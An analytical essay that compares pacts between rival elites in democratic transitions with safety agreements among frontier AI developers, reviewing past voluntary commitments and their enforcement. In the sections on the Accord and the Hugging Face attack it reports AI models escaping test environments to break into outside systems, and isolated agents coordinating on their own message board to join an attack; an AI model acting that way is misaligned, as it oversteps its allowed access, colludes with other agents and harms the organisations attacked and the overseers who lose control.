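# What pacts between rival elites in democratic transitions suggest about binding agreements among frontier AI developers

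## What an elite pact is and what would make one binding

An elite pact is a negotiated agreement between rival leaderships that sets rules for the use of power and guarantees each side's most important interests. Political scientists took up the idea in the 1980s to explain how dictatorships in southern Europe and Latin America had given way to elected governments without war or revolution. Spain is the standard example. As General Franco's regime neared its end in the mid-1970s, insiders began meeting leaders of the banned opposition at secret dinners, and their compromises became known as "restaurant agreements". The left gave up its plans for a revolution and a republic and accepted a king, as Encarnación recounts in *The Legacy of Transitions* (2003). In return, the regime's reformers legalised political parties and trade unions, dismantled Franco's state-run union and granted limited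 autonomy to regions such as Catalonia.

These people had been enemies for forty years, and each side had good reason to expect the other to cheat. The usual explanation for why they accepted limits anyway is that each side could see an outcome worse than compromise and could not be sure of avoiding it alone. Often that condition isn't met. Przeworski argues in *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, an early paper on the subject, that compromise becomes possible only when some members of the ruling bloc look outside it for support. When a cohesive regime faces popular unrest, physical force decides the outcome, which he thought was why most dictatorships up to that time had fallen only on the battlefield.

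Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now face a similar question. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace of development. Within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Berkowitz (2026) suggested in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that public restraint may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms, a motive that students of transitions would recognise. In theory any of these companies could have slowed down already, but according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), competition, the pursuit of profit and a White House anxious to stay ahead of China stood in the way. Later that month six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord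 on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a page of voluntary commitments on safety controls.

### The definition

Most scholars start from the definition in Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter's 1986 book *Tentative Conclusions about Uncertain Democracies*. In the wording that Encarnación quotes, a pact lets a small group of actors write or rewrite the "rules governing the exercise of power", and it rests on each actor's promise to protect the others' vital interests. Decades later, in *Reflections on 'Transitology'*, Schmitter wrote that the rules tend to cover how elections will work, what standing parties will have and what kind of executive will govern. The promises protect interests such as a general's freedom from prison or a party's legal existence.

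Iakovlev (2022), in *Preconditions for pacted transitions from authoritarian rule*, defines a pact as a negotiated agreement that includes elites in power and elites in opposition, sets rules, and rests on mutual guarantees of vital interests. Iakovlev needed a definition this strict to sort 45 attempts at pacted transitions since 1974. To count, the two sides had to negotiate about democratisation in the same room, inside the country, without a foreign power commanding the talks.

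The split is useful because the parts can fail separately. Iakovlev counts the negotiation as a failure when one side did not deliver the guarantees it had promised. When the talks succeeded but the rules were weak or missing, the result is a pact without democratisation. An AI agreement could fail in either way. One developer might comply and be ruined because its partners did not deliver the guarantees they had promised, or every developer might keep rules that are too weak to matter.

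Iakovlev added the requirement that both rulers and opposition take part, to exclude bargains within one camp. This also excludes one of the most discussed pacts, Venezuela's Pact of Punto Fijo, because the dictator had already fled when three opposition parties signed it in 1958. An agreement among AI developers would look more like Punto Fijo than like Spain's transition, since no developer governs the others. "Elite pact" therefore means an agreement between any rival leaderships here, while "pacted transition" refers only to a move away from authoritarian rule through negotiation between those in power and the opposition.

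### What a pact is not

Schmitter and the political scientist Terry Karl distinguished four ways out of autocracy: reform, revolution, pact and imposition. By "reform" they meant change that a mass movement forces on a regime. Newspapers often use the word for change that rulers hand down, which Schmitter and Karl called imposition. Schmitter explains that in an imposition the rulers keep enough control to dictate both the content and the pace of events. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, did not need an opposition's agreement to introduce contested elections in the Soviet Union in 1989. A revolution removes one of the parties altogether. In Portugal in 1974, junior officers overthrew the dictatorship, and its leaders had nothing left to bargain with.

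A civil-war settlement comes closer to a pact, because enemies negotiate and guarantee each other's survival. Unlike a pact, it also has to stop armies from fighting and disarm them, as El Salvador's government and guerrillas agreed to do in 1992. The distinction isn't sharp, since Colombia's pact of the 1950s ended years of killing between followers of the two parties whose leaders signed it.

Treaties bind states, which have no authority above them. ABC News reports that Amodei compared a speed limit on AI to Cold War arms control. An example of such arms control is the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers. A commercial contract has a narrower purpose and a stronger enforcer. When an AI developer rents computing capacity from a cloud company, the two companies don't have to settle who will hold power over the other in ten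 years, and if the capacity never arrives, the developer can sue for its losses.

Of the arrangements that resemble a pact, a cartel is the hardest to distinguish from one. In a cartel, competitors agree to restrain competition at the expense of outsiders, as the makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, did when they fixed prices in the 1990s. Przeworski, quoted by Encarnación, warned that pacts can become "cartels of incumbents against contenders". AI companies already face this accusation. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit whose plaintiffs claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Whatever the merits of the case, an agreement to slow down restricts what competitors offer customers, even if the motives are good. The best way to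 tell a pact from a cartel is to ask whom the restraint protects, though the signatories are poor judges of that.

### The transitions

Ten countries supply most of the historical evidence in what follows. They differ a good deal in how closely they fit the definition.

- Spain, 1975–78: regime reformers and the opposition negotiated the end of the dictatorship, including the Moncloa accord of 1977 on economic and political reform.
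- Venezuela, 1958: three parties agreed at Punto Fijo to respect elections and share the benefits of office.
- Colombia, 1957–58: Liberals and Conservatives agreed to take turns in the presidency.
- Uruguay, 1984: military commanders and party leaders settled the terms for a return to elections.
- Poland, 1989: the Communist government and the Solidarity trade union met at a Round Table, with the Catholic Church present.
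- South Africa, 1990–94: the white minority government and the African National Congress negotiated majority rule.
- Kenya, 2008: two rivals shared power after a disputed election and weeks of killing.
- Tunisia, 2011–13: after the dictator's fall, a trade union federation helped to bring hostile parties to agreement.
- Egypt, 2011–13: bargaining over the transition collapsed, and the army removed President Mohamed Morsi.
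- Sudan, 2019: generals and civilians agreed to share power, until the army seized it in 2021. (The Sudanese case in Iakovlev's data is an earlier one, from 1985.)

### Three meanings of "binding"

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Those are different claims. People use "binding" for at least three properties, and an agreement can have one without the others.

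Legal force is the most familiar. An agreement is legally binding if a court or regulator will compel a party to keep it or penalize that party for breaking it. Negotiators in a dictatorship can seldom rely on this, because the courts belong to the regime whose future is under discussion. AI companies have working courts, but the law may forbid the promise itself. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because a company may admit auditors whenever it likes but risks a lawsuit if it agrees with a competitor on how fast either may improve its products. The Accord has no legal force of its own, though its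 signatories left room for some later. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line saying that it may eventually make sense to turn the Accord's steps into laws and regulations.

An agreement can also be self-enforcing, which means that each party keeps it without outside intervention because breaking it would leave that party worse off. Usually this is because the other side can retaliate. Trade unions illustrate this in Iakovlev's account of why some transitions succeed. A union that survived the dictatorship can still call a strike after the handover. Strikes damage the economy and are harder to repress than street protests, so politicians have to consider that threat before breaking their promises. A later section uses game theory to work out the exact conditions under which an agreement enforces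 itself.

The threat of moral or reputational damage can also bind a party to a pact, and this is all that "morally binding" can mean. A party that breaks its word loses standing with people whose opinion it needs. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, applied this pressure on the night of 12 September. According to Berkowitz, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, everyone would know the whole thing had been an election stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain). Reputation can also work through recruitment. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. He writes that after a few such messages the other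 companies become much more interested in the practice, though he has an obvious interest in believing this. Reputation restrains a company only if outsiders can see the breach and care about it, and if the gain from the breach is not too large. At the AI industry's present valuations, that last condition is hard to meet.

Reputation and self-enforcement overlap, since lost standing is one of the consequences that leave a party worse off for breaking a pact. It still helps to distinguish them, because a partner that can retaliate has a reason to watch closely, while the public may lose interest.

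### The commitment problem

Two sides can honestly want a deal and still fail to make it if nothing binds them to their promises. For example, a general who rules a country and an opposition leader who wants elections may both prefer a peaceful handover to another year of strikes and shootings. The general will leave if nobody prosecutes him afterwards, and the opposition leader agrees, perhaps sincerely. But after the handover, the new government commands the police and appoints the prosecutors, and the general no longer commands anyone. Voters may want a trial, and the new president would lose very little by breaking the promise. The general can foresee this, so he stays in power, and both sides lose a bargain they wanted.

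This is a commitment problem. A deal would benefit everyone, but some party will later gain by breaking it, so the others will not rely on it. Goodwill does not solve the problem, because the general is less worried about the opposition leader's character now than about the incentives that leader will have as president. An organisation can help if its power outlasts the handover and its promises do not depend on one person. Iakovlev credits the established unions and the Catholic Church with this credibility because they are old and hierarchical and survive changes of leader.

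Suppose two AI developers would both prefer a slower race. Each promises to postpone its next large training run, the long computation that produces a new model, for three months while researchers test the current one. If one keeps its promise and the other secretly goes ahead, the cheat ends up with the better model and probably the customers. Both companies can see this, so neither slows down. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes the same problem. It says that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

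In the transition, only the general has to fear the period after the handover. In the AI case, both developers are tempted to break their agreement at the same time, and secrecy protects whichever one does. Verification, or checking that the other parties are complying, therefore matters far more in the AI case. An amnesty needs little checking because everyone can see when a trial begins.

The two cases are more alike if a lead in AI helps a developer extend that lead. Amodei writes that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. If so, and a developer uses three months of secrecy to accelerate its own research, retaliation may come too late to matter by the time its rival finds out. The rival would then be in the retired general's position, with a broken promise and no way to punish anyone.

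### Who could sign an AI pact, and what they could promise

Developers are the obvious parties to a pact. A developer can make promises about its own conduct, such as that it will test a model before release, admit outside evaluators, delay a training run or report accidents. Amodei's September plan starts with a promise that each company will give a team of outside evaluators the same access to its premises and systems as employees have. Anthropic made that commitment on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. A promise to respect common limits on the speed of progress is different, because it is worth keeping only if the developer's rivals respect the limits too.

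The companies have also disagreed about whether they should set such limits themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that leading developers find a coordinated way to pause that would let each verify that rivals abroad had stopped or slowed. The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must determine the rules, as Chan and O'Brien report in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026).

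Suppliers of chips and cloud computing could promise, as developers cannot, to report unusually large orders or to stop serving a customer that broke the agreement. They could do this because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised processors. A supplier that made such a promise would become a guarantor, an outsider that punishes violations after the signing, but it would lose sales to its best customers. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, signed the Accord, but the steps that Rugaber and colleagues list are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all of which concern how a company governs itself. Google would be both a developer of frontier models and a supplier of chip designs and rented computing power.

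Unlike companies, governments can oblige everyone to comply, including firms that refused to sign. They can also exempt an agreement from antitrust law and negotiate with other governments. In November Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. But any one government's reach is limited, and Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese developers allows. Governments also have a commitment problem, because a later Congress can repeal whatever this one enacts, and a company that gave up its lead in exchange for a law would not regain it if the law were repealed.

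## What AI developers have promised so far and what they have kept

AI developers have made four main sets of collective promises about safety since 2023, each at the invitation of a government. Only the European Union's code of practice has a law behind it. Under the other three, a company that breaks a promise risks little more than its reputation.

| Promise | Signatories | Main duties | Deadlines | If a company breaks it |
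|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 companies in two rounds, then Apple in 2024 | Test models before release, guard them against theft, label AI-generated content, share information about risks | None | No penalty |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, with four more later | Publish a safety framework, set limits on severe risks, halt a model that cannot stay within them | February 2025 for the framework | No penalty |
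| EU code of practice, 2025 | More than two dozen companies; xAI signed one chapter of three and Meta refused | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, document models, respect copyright | Legal duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the company has also broken the AI Act |
| The Accord, 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX (xAI) and Nvidia | Four layers of internal and external oversight | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No penalty |

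### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted a list of eight commitments drawn up with the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability accepted a matching list in September. *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, gives the main duties: testing systems inside and outside the company before release, investing in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, watermarking or otherwise labeling AI-generated content, and sharing information about risks and vulnerabilities. Other commitments, such as developing AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, were so broad that it is hard to imagine a company failing to meet them.

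The list had no deadlines. Where it mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than the best then available, so companies could keep selling their existing products as before. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* pointed out at the time that companies faced no punishment for failing to follow through. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can in principle treat a false public promise as deception, but it would have to show that the promise was specific enough to be false.

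The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. According to Akin, the administration was preparing an executive order and intended to seek bipartisan legislation. Three years later, Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety, so the commitments still serve in its place.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. They included most of the American frontier developers, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later.

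Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework describes how the company measures severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it will do as a model approaches that level. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below that level.

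That is the strongest promise AI developers have made together, and as written, it is a conditional pause. But each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them later, so two companies with very different tolerance for risk could both be keeping the promise. The signatories also appointed nobody to decide whether a threshold had been crossed.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act already requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to document them and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These obligations are broad, so independent experts wrote a code of practice on how to meet them. The European Commission published it in July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

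Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the code. Other companies have to demonstrate it some other way, and the Commission has warned them to expect more requests for information. The Commission also said that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet put everything in place as acting in good faith. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines, and it can take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting them.

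Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. By refusing, Meta gave up a convenient way to prove compliance. It must still follow the Act, whereas a company that refuses to join a purely voluntary scheme takes on no obligations.

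The code is also much more specific than the American promises. A signatory has between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. A regulator can check whether a company met that deadline, but has no clear test for whether a company has kept the American promise to invest in cybersecurity.

### The Accord of 2026

In June 2026, two months before the Accord, Trump ordered officials to write a framework for another voluntary arrangement, in which companies could let the government review their advanced models. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details by the day of the meeting to present it. The White House would not say whether it would ever publish the text, and unless it does, outsiders can't hold companies to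 what they agreed to. After the meeting, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy.

Trump published the Accord on his social network on 29 September, with one page of text and one of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the Accord covers today's models as well as any future ones that outthink people.

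Companies that train and deploy frontier models should, under the Accord, set up four layers of oversight:

- **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
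- **An external auditor or evaluator** makes an independent assessment of whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board** oversees the whole system, receives reports from the control teams and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The internal controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). This wording followed a summer of such incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond their tests.

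This is a sensible design for corporate oversight, because the people who run the controls are not the only ones who judge them. But it is a weak obligation, since its operative verb is "should". The text names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) observed, and each company is free to choose its own. The auditor reports to the company's board, which could withhold a damning report from the government, competitors and the public without breaking the Accord. None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may improve it, so a developer could comply fully and still race its competitors.

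*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump instead called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. They might catch a criminal who misuses a model, but they have no obvious role when a company neglects its own audit. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which has the best claim to pursue a company for breaking a public promise.

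Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the Accord only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said it showed that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks thought the job was done. If Basu is right, this matters for anyone who hopes for a stronger Accord, because Sacks speaks for the administration, which would have to strengthen it.

The six companies were given deadlines on 3 December, after the administration's AI task force met them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The commitment on the board committee is the weakest. The companies "will aim to"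 have the committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Neither date has passed, so nobody knows yet whether the companies will meet them. Meeting both would prove less than it seems to, because an auditor hired on 31 December may have no agreed standards to audit against for another month, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In January, outsiders can check whether each of the six companies has hired an auditor. Judging the quality of the audits will take longer and will depend on whether the companies let anyone see them.

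### How well companies kept the earlier promises

The most systematic study of the 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues. They broke each of the eight commitments into specific criteria and searched for public evidence that each of the sixteen companies met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half.

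The results differed even more by type of promise. On the security of model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model, the average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. These low scores mostly reflect how little the companies disclose. A company has good reason not to publish the details of its defences, and a study based on public documents has to score silence as failure, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The secrecy is still a serious problem for this kind of promise, because outsiders can't tell a company that protects its weights well from one that hardly bothers.

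The sixteen companies are also in different businesses. A promise to watermark AI-generated images matters much more for a company that runs an image generator than for one that mainly sells chips, so comparing their total scores is risky. A high score may also partly reflect a large communications department.

Twelve of the twenty signatories to the Seoul promises had published a framework by the end of 2025. Publication is the easiest part of those promises to check. xAI released a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but it missed that deadline and published the final version in August 2025.

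*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the quality of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score only 52%. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. Earlier ratings by SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the paper, gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

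These numbers are not rates of broken promises, because the Seoul signatories never agreed to manage risk as well as an airline or a nuclear plant does. A company could keep every commitment it made and still score 20%. The study by Wang and colleagues comes closer to measuring whether companies kept their promises, while the one by Stelling and colleagues shows how little those promises required.

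Disputes over individual cases are often about definitions. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the model's safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said the March release was experimental, so the usual documentation was not yet due. The signatories had not defined "release" or appointed anyone to settle such disputes.

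Some of the most telling evidence has come from inside the companies and could not have been found in their published policies. In July 2023 OpenAI made an unusually precise promise, though only on its own behalf, to give a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received close to that amount. More recently *The New York Times* obtained company emails about OpenAI's security. As Duball recounts, staff concerns went unheeded for months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

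The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in the companies' promises. *Do not accept*, a campaign website, summarises investigations which found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another and from the internet, had set up their own message board during a test. Around 700 of them joined the attack. In 2023 the companies had promised to test models before releasing them, but this harm came from a test, so OpenAI could keep that promise and still cause harm of this kind.

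The same website lists ten broken pledges in one of the newest tallies of its kind. The first is from Anthropic, which promised in 2023 to pause development that it could not make safe. It dropped that promise in 2026, arguing that stopping made no sense if rivals raced ahead. The Seoul text has no explicit exception for racing rivals. But the site is a campaigner's list of failures and does not count the promises that companies kept, so readers can't use it to work out how often companies break their promises.

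Companies have kept some of their promises. The July 2023 announcement included a promise to create or join a body for sharing safety information, and within a week Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Frontier Model Forum. Most of the leading American developers also published safety frameworks after Seoul. On the whole, companies have been better at producing documents and institutions than at accepting limits that require some sacrifice. The evidence for this pattern is patchy, because promises that require sacrifice are rare and the hardest to check.

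### Whether any of these promises is a pact

A pact needs both rules and a guarantee of its members' vital interests. All four sets of promises contain rules, but none contains such a guarantee, for example an assurance that a company will not be ruined, overtaken or shut out of the market because it complied.

Meta and Anthropic made parallel promises to a government rather than to each other. If Meta had skipped its safety tests in 2023, Anthropic would have lost nothing that Meta owed it, and its own duty to test would have stayed the same. Under Colombia's pact, by contrast, a party that refused to hand over the presidency would have denied the other its promised turn, and the other party could have stopped cooperating.

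There are two small exceptions, in which developers made commitments to their rivals. The 2023 signatories agreed to share information about risks with each other as well as with governments. In the Accord, according to Mascellino, the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. So far, these commitments only require the companies to attend meetings and share information candidly. Regular meetings could be the start of a real pact, since Spain's regime reformers and opposition also began by having dinner together, but they could equally produce a standard that every company already meets.

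The EU code has greater force but is less like a pact. The Commission could enforce the Act even if no company had signed the code, and signatories gain an easier relationship with their regulator. A rival's breach does not release a signatory from any of its obligations.

The Accord's text contains no promise from Trump to hold off on regulation if the companies police themselves, though one could argue that this bargain is implicit. Trump opposes federal legislation, and freedom from heavy regulation is plausibly a vital interest of these companies. But neither Congress nor the next president is a party to the Accord. If the companies think it protects them from regulation, they are in a weaker position than a general who gives up power for an amnesty, since he at least has a promise from his successors.

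Antitrust law helps explain why AI companies make promises to governments and not to each other. The legal risk of making agreements with competitors pushes companies towards promises that those competitors have the least reason to rely on.

AI developers have never made a pact, so their record so far is weak evidence of whether they would keep one. They might keep a pact better than they have kept their existing promises, since a rival that had restrained itself in return would have a strong motive to watch for cheating. They might also keep it less well, because publishing a framework takes a few months of staff time, while limiting the speed of development could make a company lose its lead.

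### The case for voluntary promises and the case against

The companies' best argument for voluntary promises is speed. The Accord came seventeen days after Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace. The EU took more than three years to turn the first draft of its AI Act into a law in force, and the main duties started later still. Voluntary promises can also change as quickly as the technology does. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technological progress and an "elusive" consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier congressional task force on AI, as Duball reports. A statute based on those proposals might now protect people from the wrong things.

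Supporters also see voluntary standards as something to build on. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, uses another name for the Accord and calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but warns that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Huang said there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If that were true, companies would have little need to promise anything, because safety measures would cover their own costs.

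Critics think the promises replace law when they should lead to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that, without a change of course, the result will be "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability to show for it". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race can reduce the harm. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that AI providers increasingly set the standards against which their own systems are measured. The "minimum internal standards" due in January look like an example, unless the task force or the auditors have a say in them.

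The record of earlier promises offers evidence for both defenders and critics of voluntary commitments. Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice, became a collective promise in Seoul, and are now part of the EU code and a California law. Legislators could copy them because companies had already shown that they were workable, as defenders of voluntary promises predict. At the federal level, however, a binding requirement did not last. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made part of that year's commitments mandatory by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and twenty months later he was asking the same industry for voluntary promises again.

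## How often negotiated transitions succeed, and whether the pact is the cause

AI developers have never made a pact with each other, so the only long record of such agreements comes from politics. The broadest count, by Iakovlev, covers 45 attempts at pacted transitions. In 29 (64%), the two sides reached a deal and the country democratised. Seven more ended in a deal without democracy, and nine collapsed. The 45 include seven of the ten transitions listed earlier. Iakovlev counts Spain, Uruguay, Poland, South Africa and Tunisia as successes, Kenya as a deal without democracy and Egypt as a collapse.

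How encouraging this is for an AI pact depends on which attempts the sample includes and whether the pacts caused the democracy that followed.

### How Iakovlev counted

Iakovlev included an attempt if the rulers of a country in a major political crisis opened explicit negotiations with the opposition and the two sides held at least one round. He left out talks about ending a civil war or gaining independence. Many of the cases he considered came from existing datasets of regime change, which contain more transitions that happened than talks that failed. The sample therefore probably misses some failures, and the true success rate may be lower than 64%.

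Iakovlev measured democratisation with a 0-to-1 index from V-Dem, a research project that rates elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive. A rise of 0.15 three years after the pact counted as full democratisation, and a rise of 0.10 as partial. Three years is a short time in which to judge a transition. Iakovlev classes Taiwan's 1990 talks as a deal without democracy, although Taiwanese voters were electing their president directly by 1996.

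Ordinary statistical methods work poorly with 45 cases and several causes that may only work in combination. Iakovlev's main method is qualitative comparative analysis, which uses four facts about each attempt: whether a trade union took part, whether the Catholic Church took part, whether the opposition had an established party, and whether a party or the army ran the regime rather than one man. The researcher sorts the attempts into the sixteen possible combinations of these facts, sees which combinations nearly always ended well, and drops any fact that made no difference. Union participation is "sufficient" for success if every attempt with a union succeeded, and "necessary" if no attempt succeeded without one.

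Iakovlev's text puts a union in 16 of the talks and the Church in 13, but the individual cases add up to 17 and 14. Sorted by who took part, they ended as follows:

| Who took part | Attempts | Democracy followed | Deal without democracy | Talks collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trade union, with or without the Church | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| The Church but no union | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 23 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
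| All | 45 | 29 | 7 | 9 |

None of the talks that included a union collapsed, and all of them led to democracy except Sudan's in 1985. Of the 28 talks without a union, 13 led to democracy. In Iakovlev's terms, a union was very nearly sufficient but not necessary, since Spain and South Africa democratised without one in the talks. Countries' democracy scores also rose more over the next three years when a larger share of the population belonged to the union, which suggests that the union's size matters.

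The Church's record looks almost as good, with democracy in 12 of 14 cases, but a union was also present in nine of those 14. Two of the other five negotiations collapsed (Congo in 1992 and Ivory Coast in 2000), even though the Church played an important part in both. Five cases are too few to show whether the Church made a difference by itself.

Iakovlev also found a route to democracy that did not need a union. Pacts tended to succeed under a party or military regime if the opposition had an established party or the Church took part. Spain, Greece and South Africa followed this route, but Egypt had the same combination in 2013 and failed. The two routes together account for 69% of the democratisations, so the other 31% happened for reasons that the four facts do not capture.

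### Whether strong organisations explain both the pact and its success

The sample contains only countries whose rulers agreed to talk. It excludes Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan because their Communist leaders stayed in control when the Soviet Union broke up and had no need to negotiate. The 64% is therefore the success rate of talks that had already started, and it doesn't measure how often rivals start talks.

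Every union that took part in negotiations had organised major strikes before the regime broke down. Egypt had a large union federation, but the state controlled it and it had no seat in the talks. A union's participation may therefore be a sign that the opposition was already strong. If so, inviting a weak union to Egypt's talks would not have saved the talks.

Iakovlev concedes much of this, noting that if pacts succeed only where the opposition has strong organisations, those organisations might explain the success. They could help democracy however the old regime ended. Testing this would require comparing countries that negotiated with others that had equally strong unions but did not negotiate, which is impossible with a sample made up entirely of negotiations. Iakovlev did rule out one rival explanation, that richer countries have both stronger unions and more stable democracies, since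 the countries with a union at the talks were not significantly richer than the rest. Habits of trust and cooperation might still explain both, but the data to test that did not exist for these countries.

The three-year measure also doesn't show whether democracy lasted beyond that period. It counts Zambia's 1991 pact and Bangladesh's 1990 pact as successes, but another study, discussed below, lists both countries as having retreated from democracy, Zambia around its 1996 election and Bangladesh in the mid-2000s. Iakovlev treats such reversals as separate events, in which a later leader perverted established democratic practices. That is reasonable in a study of how democracies begin, but too generous for judging whether pacts bind, because a binding agreement is supposed to restrain later leaders too.

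### When unequal power worked better

Early theorists of transitions expected pacts to work best between sides of equal strength. If neither side can win by force, and neither knows who would win a free election, both should prefer rules that protect the loser. *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship* (McFaul 2002) tested this idea on the 28 states that had abandoned communism and found nearly the opposite.

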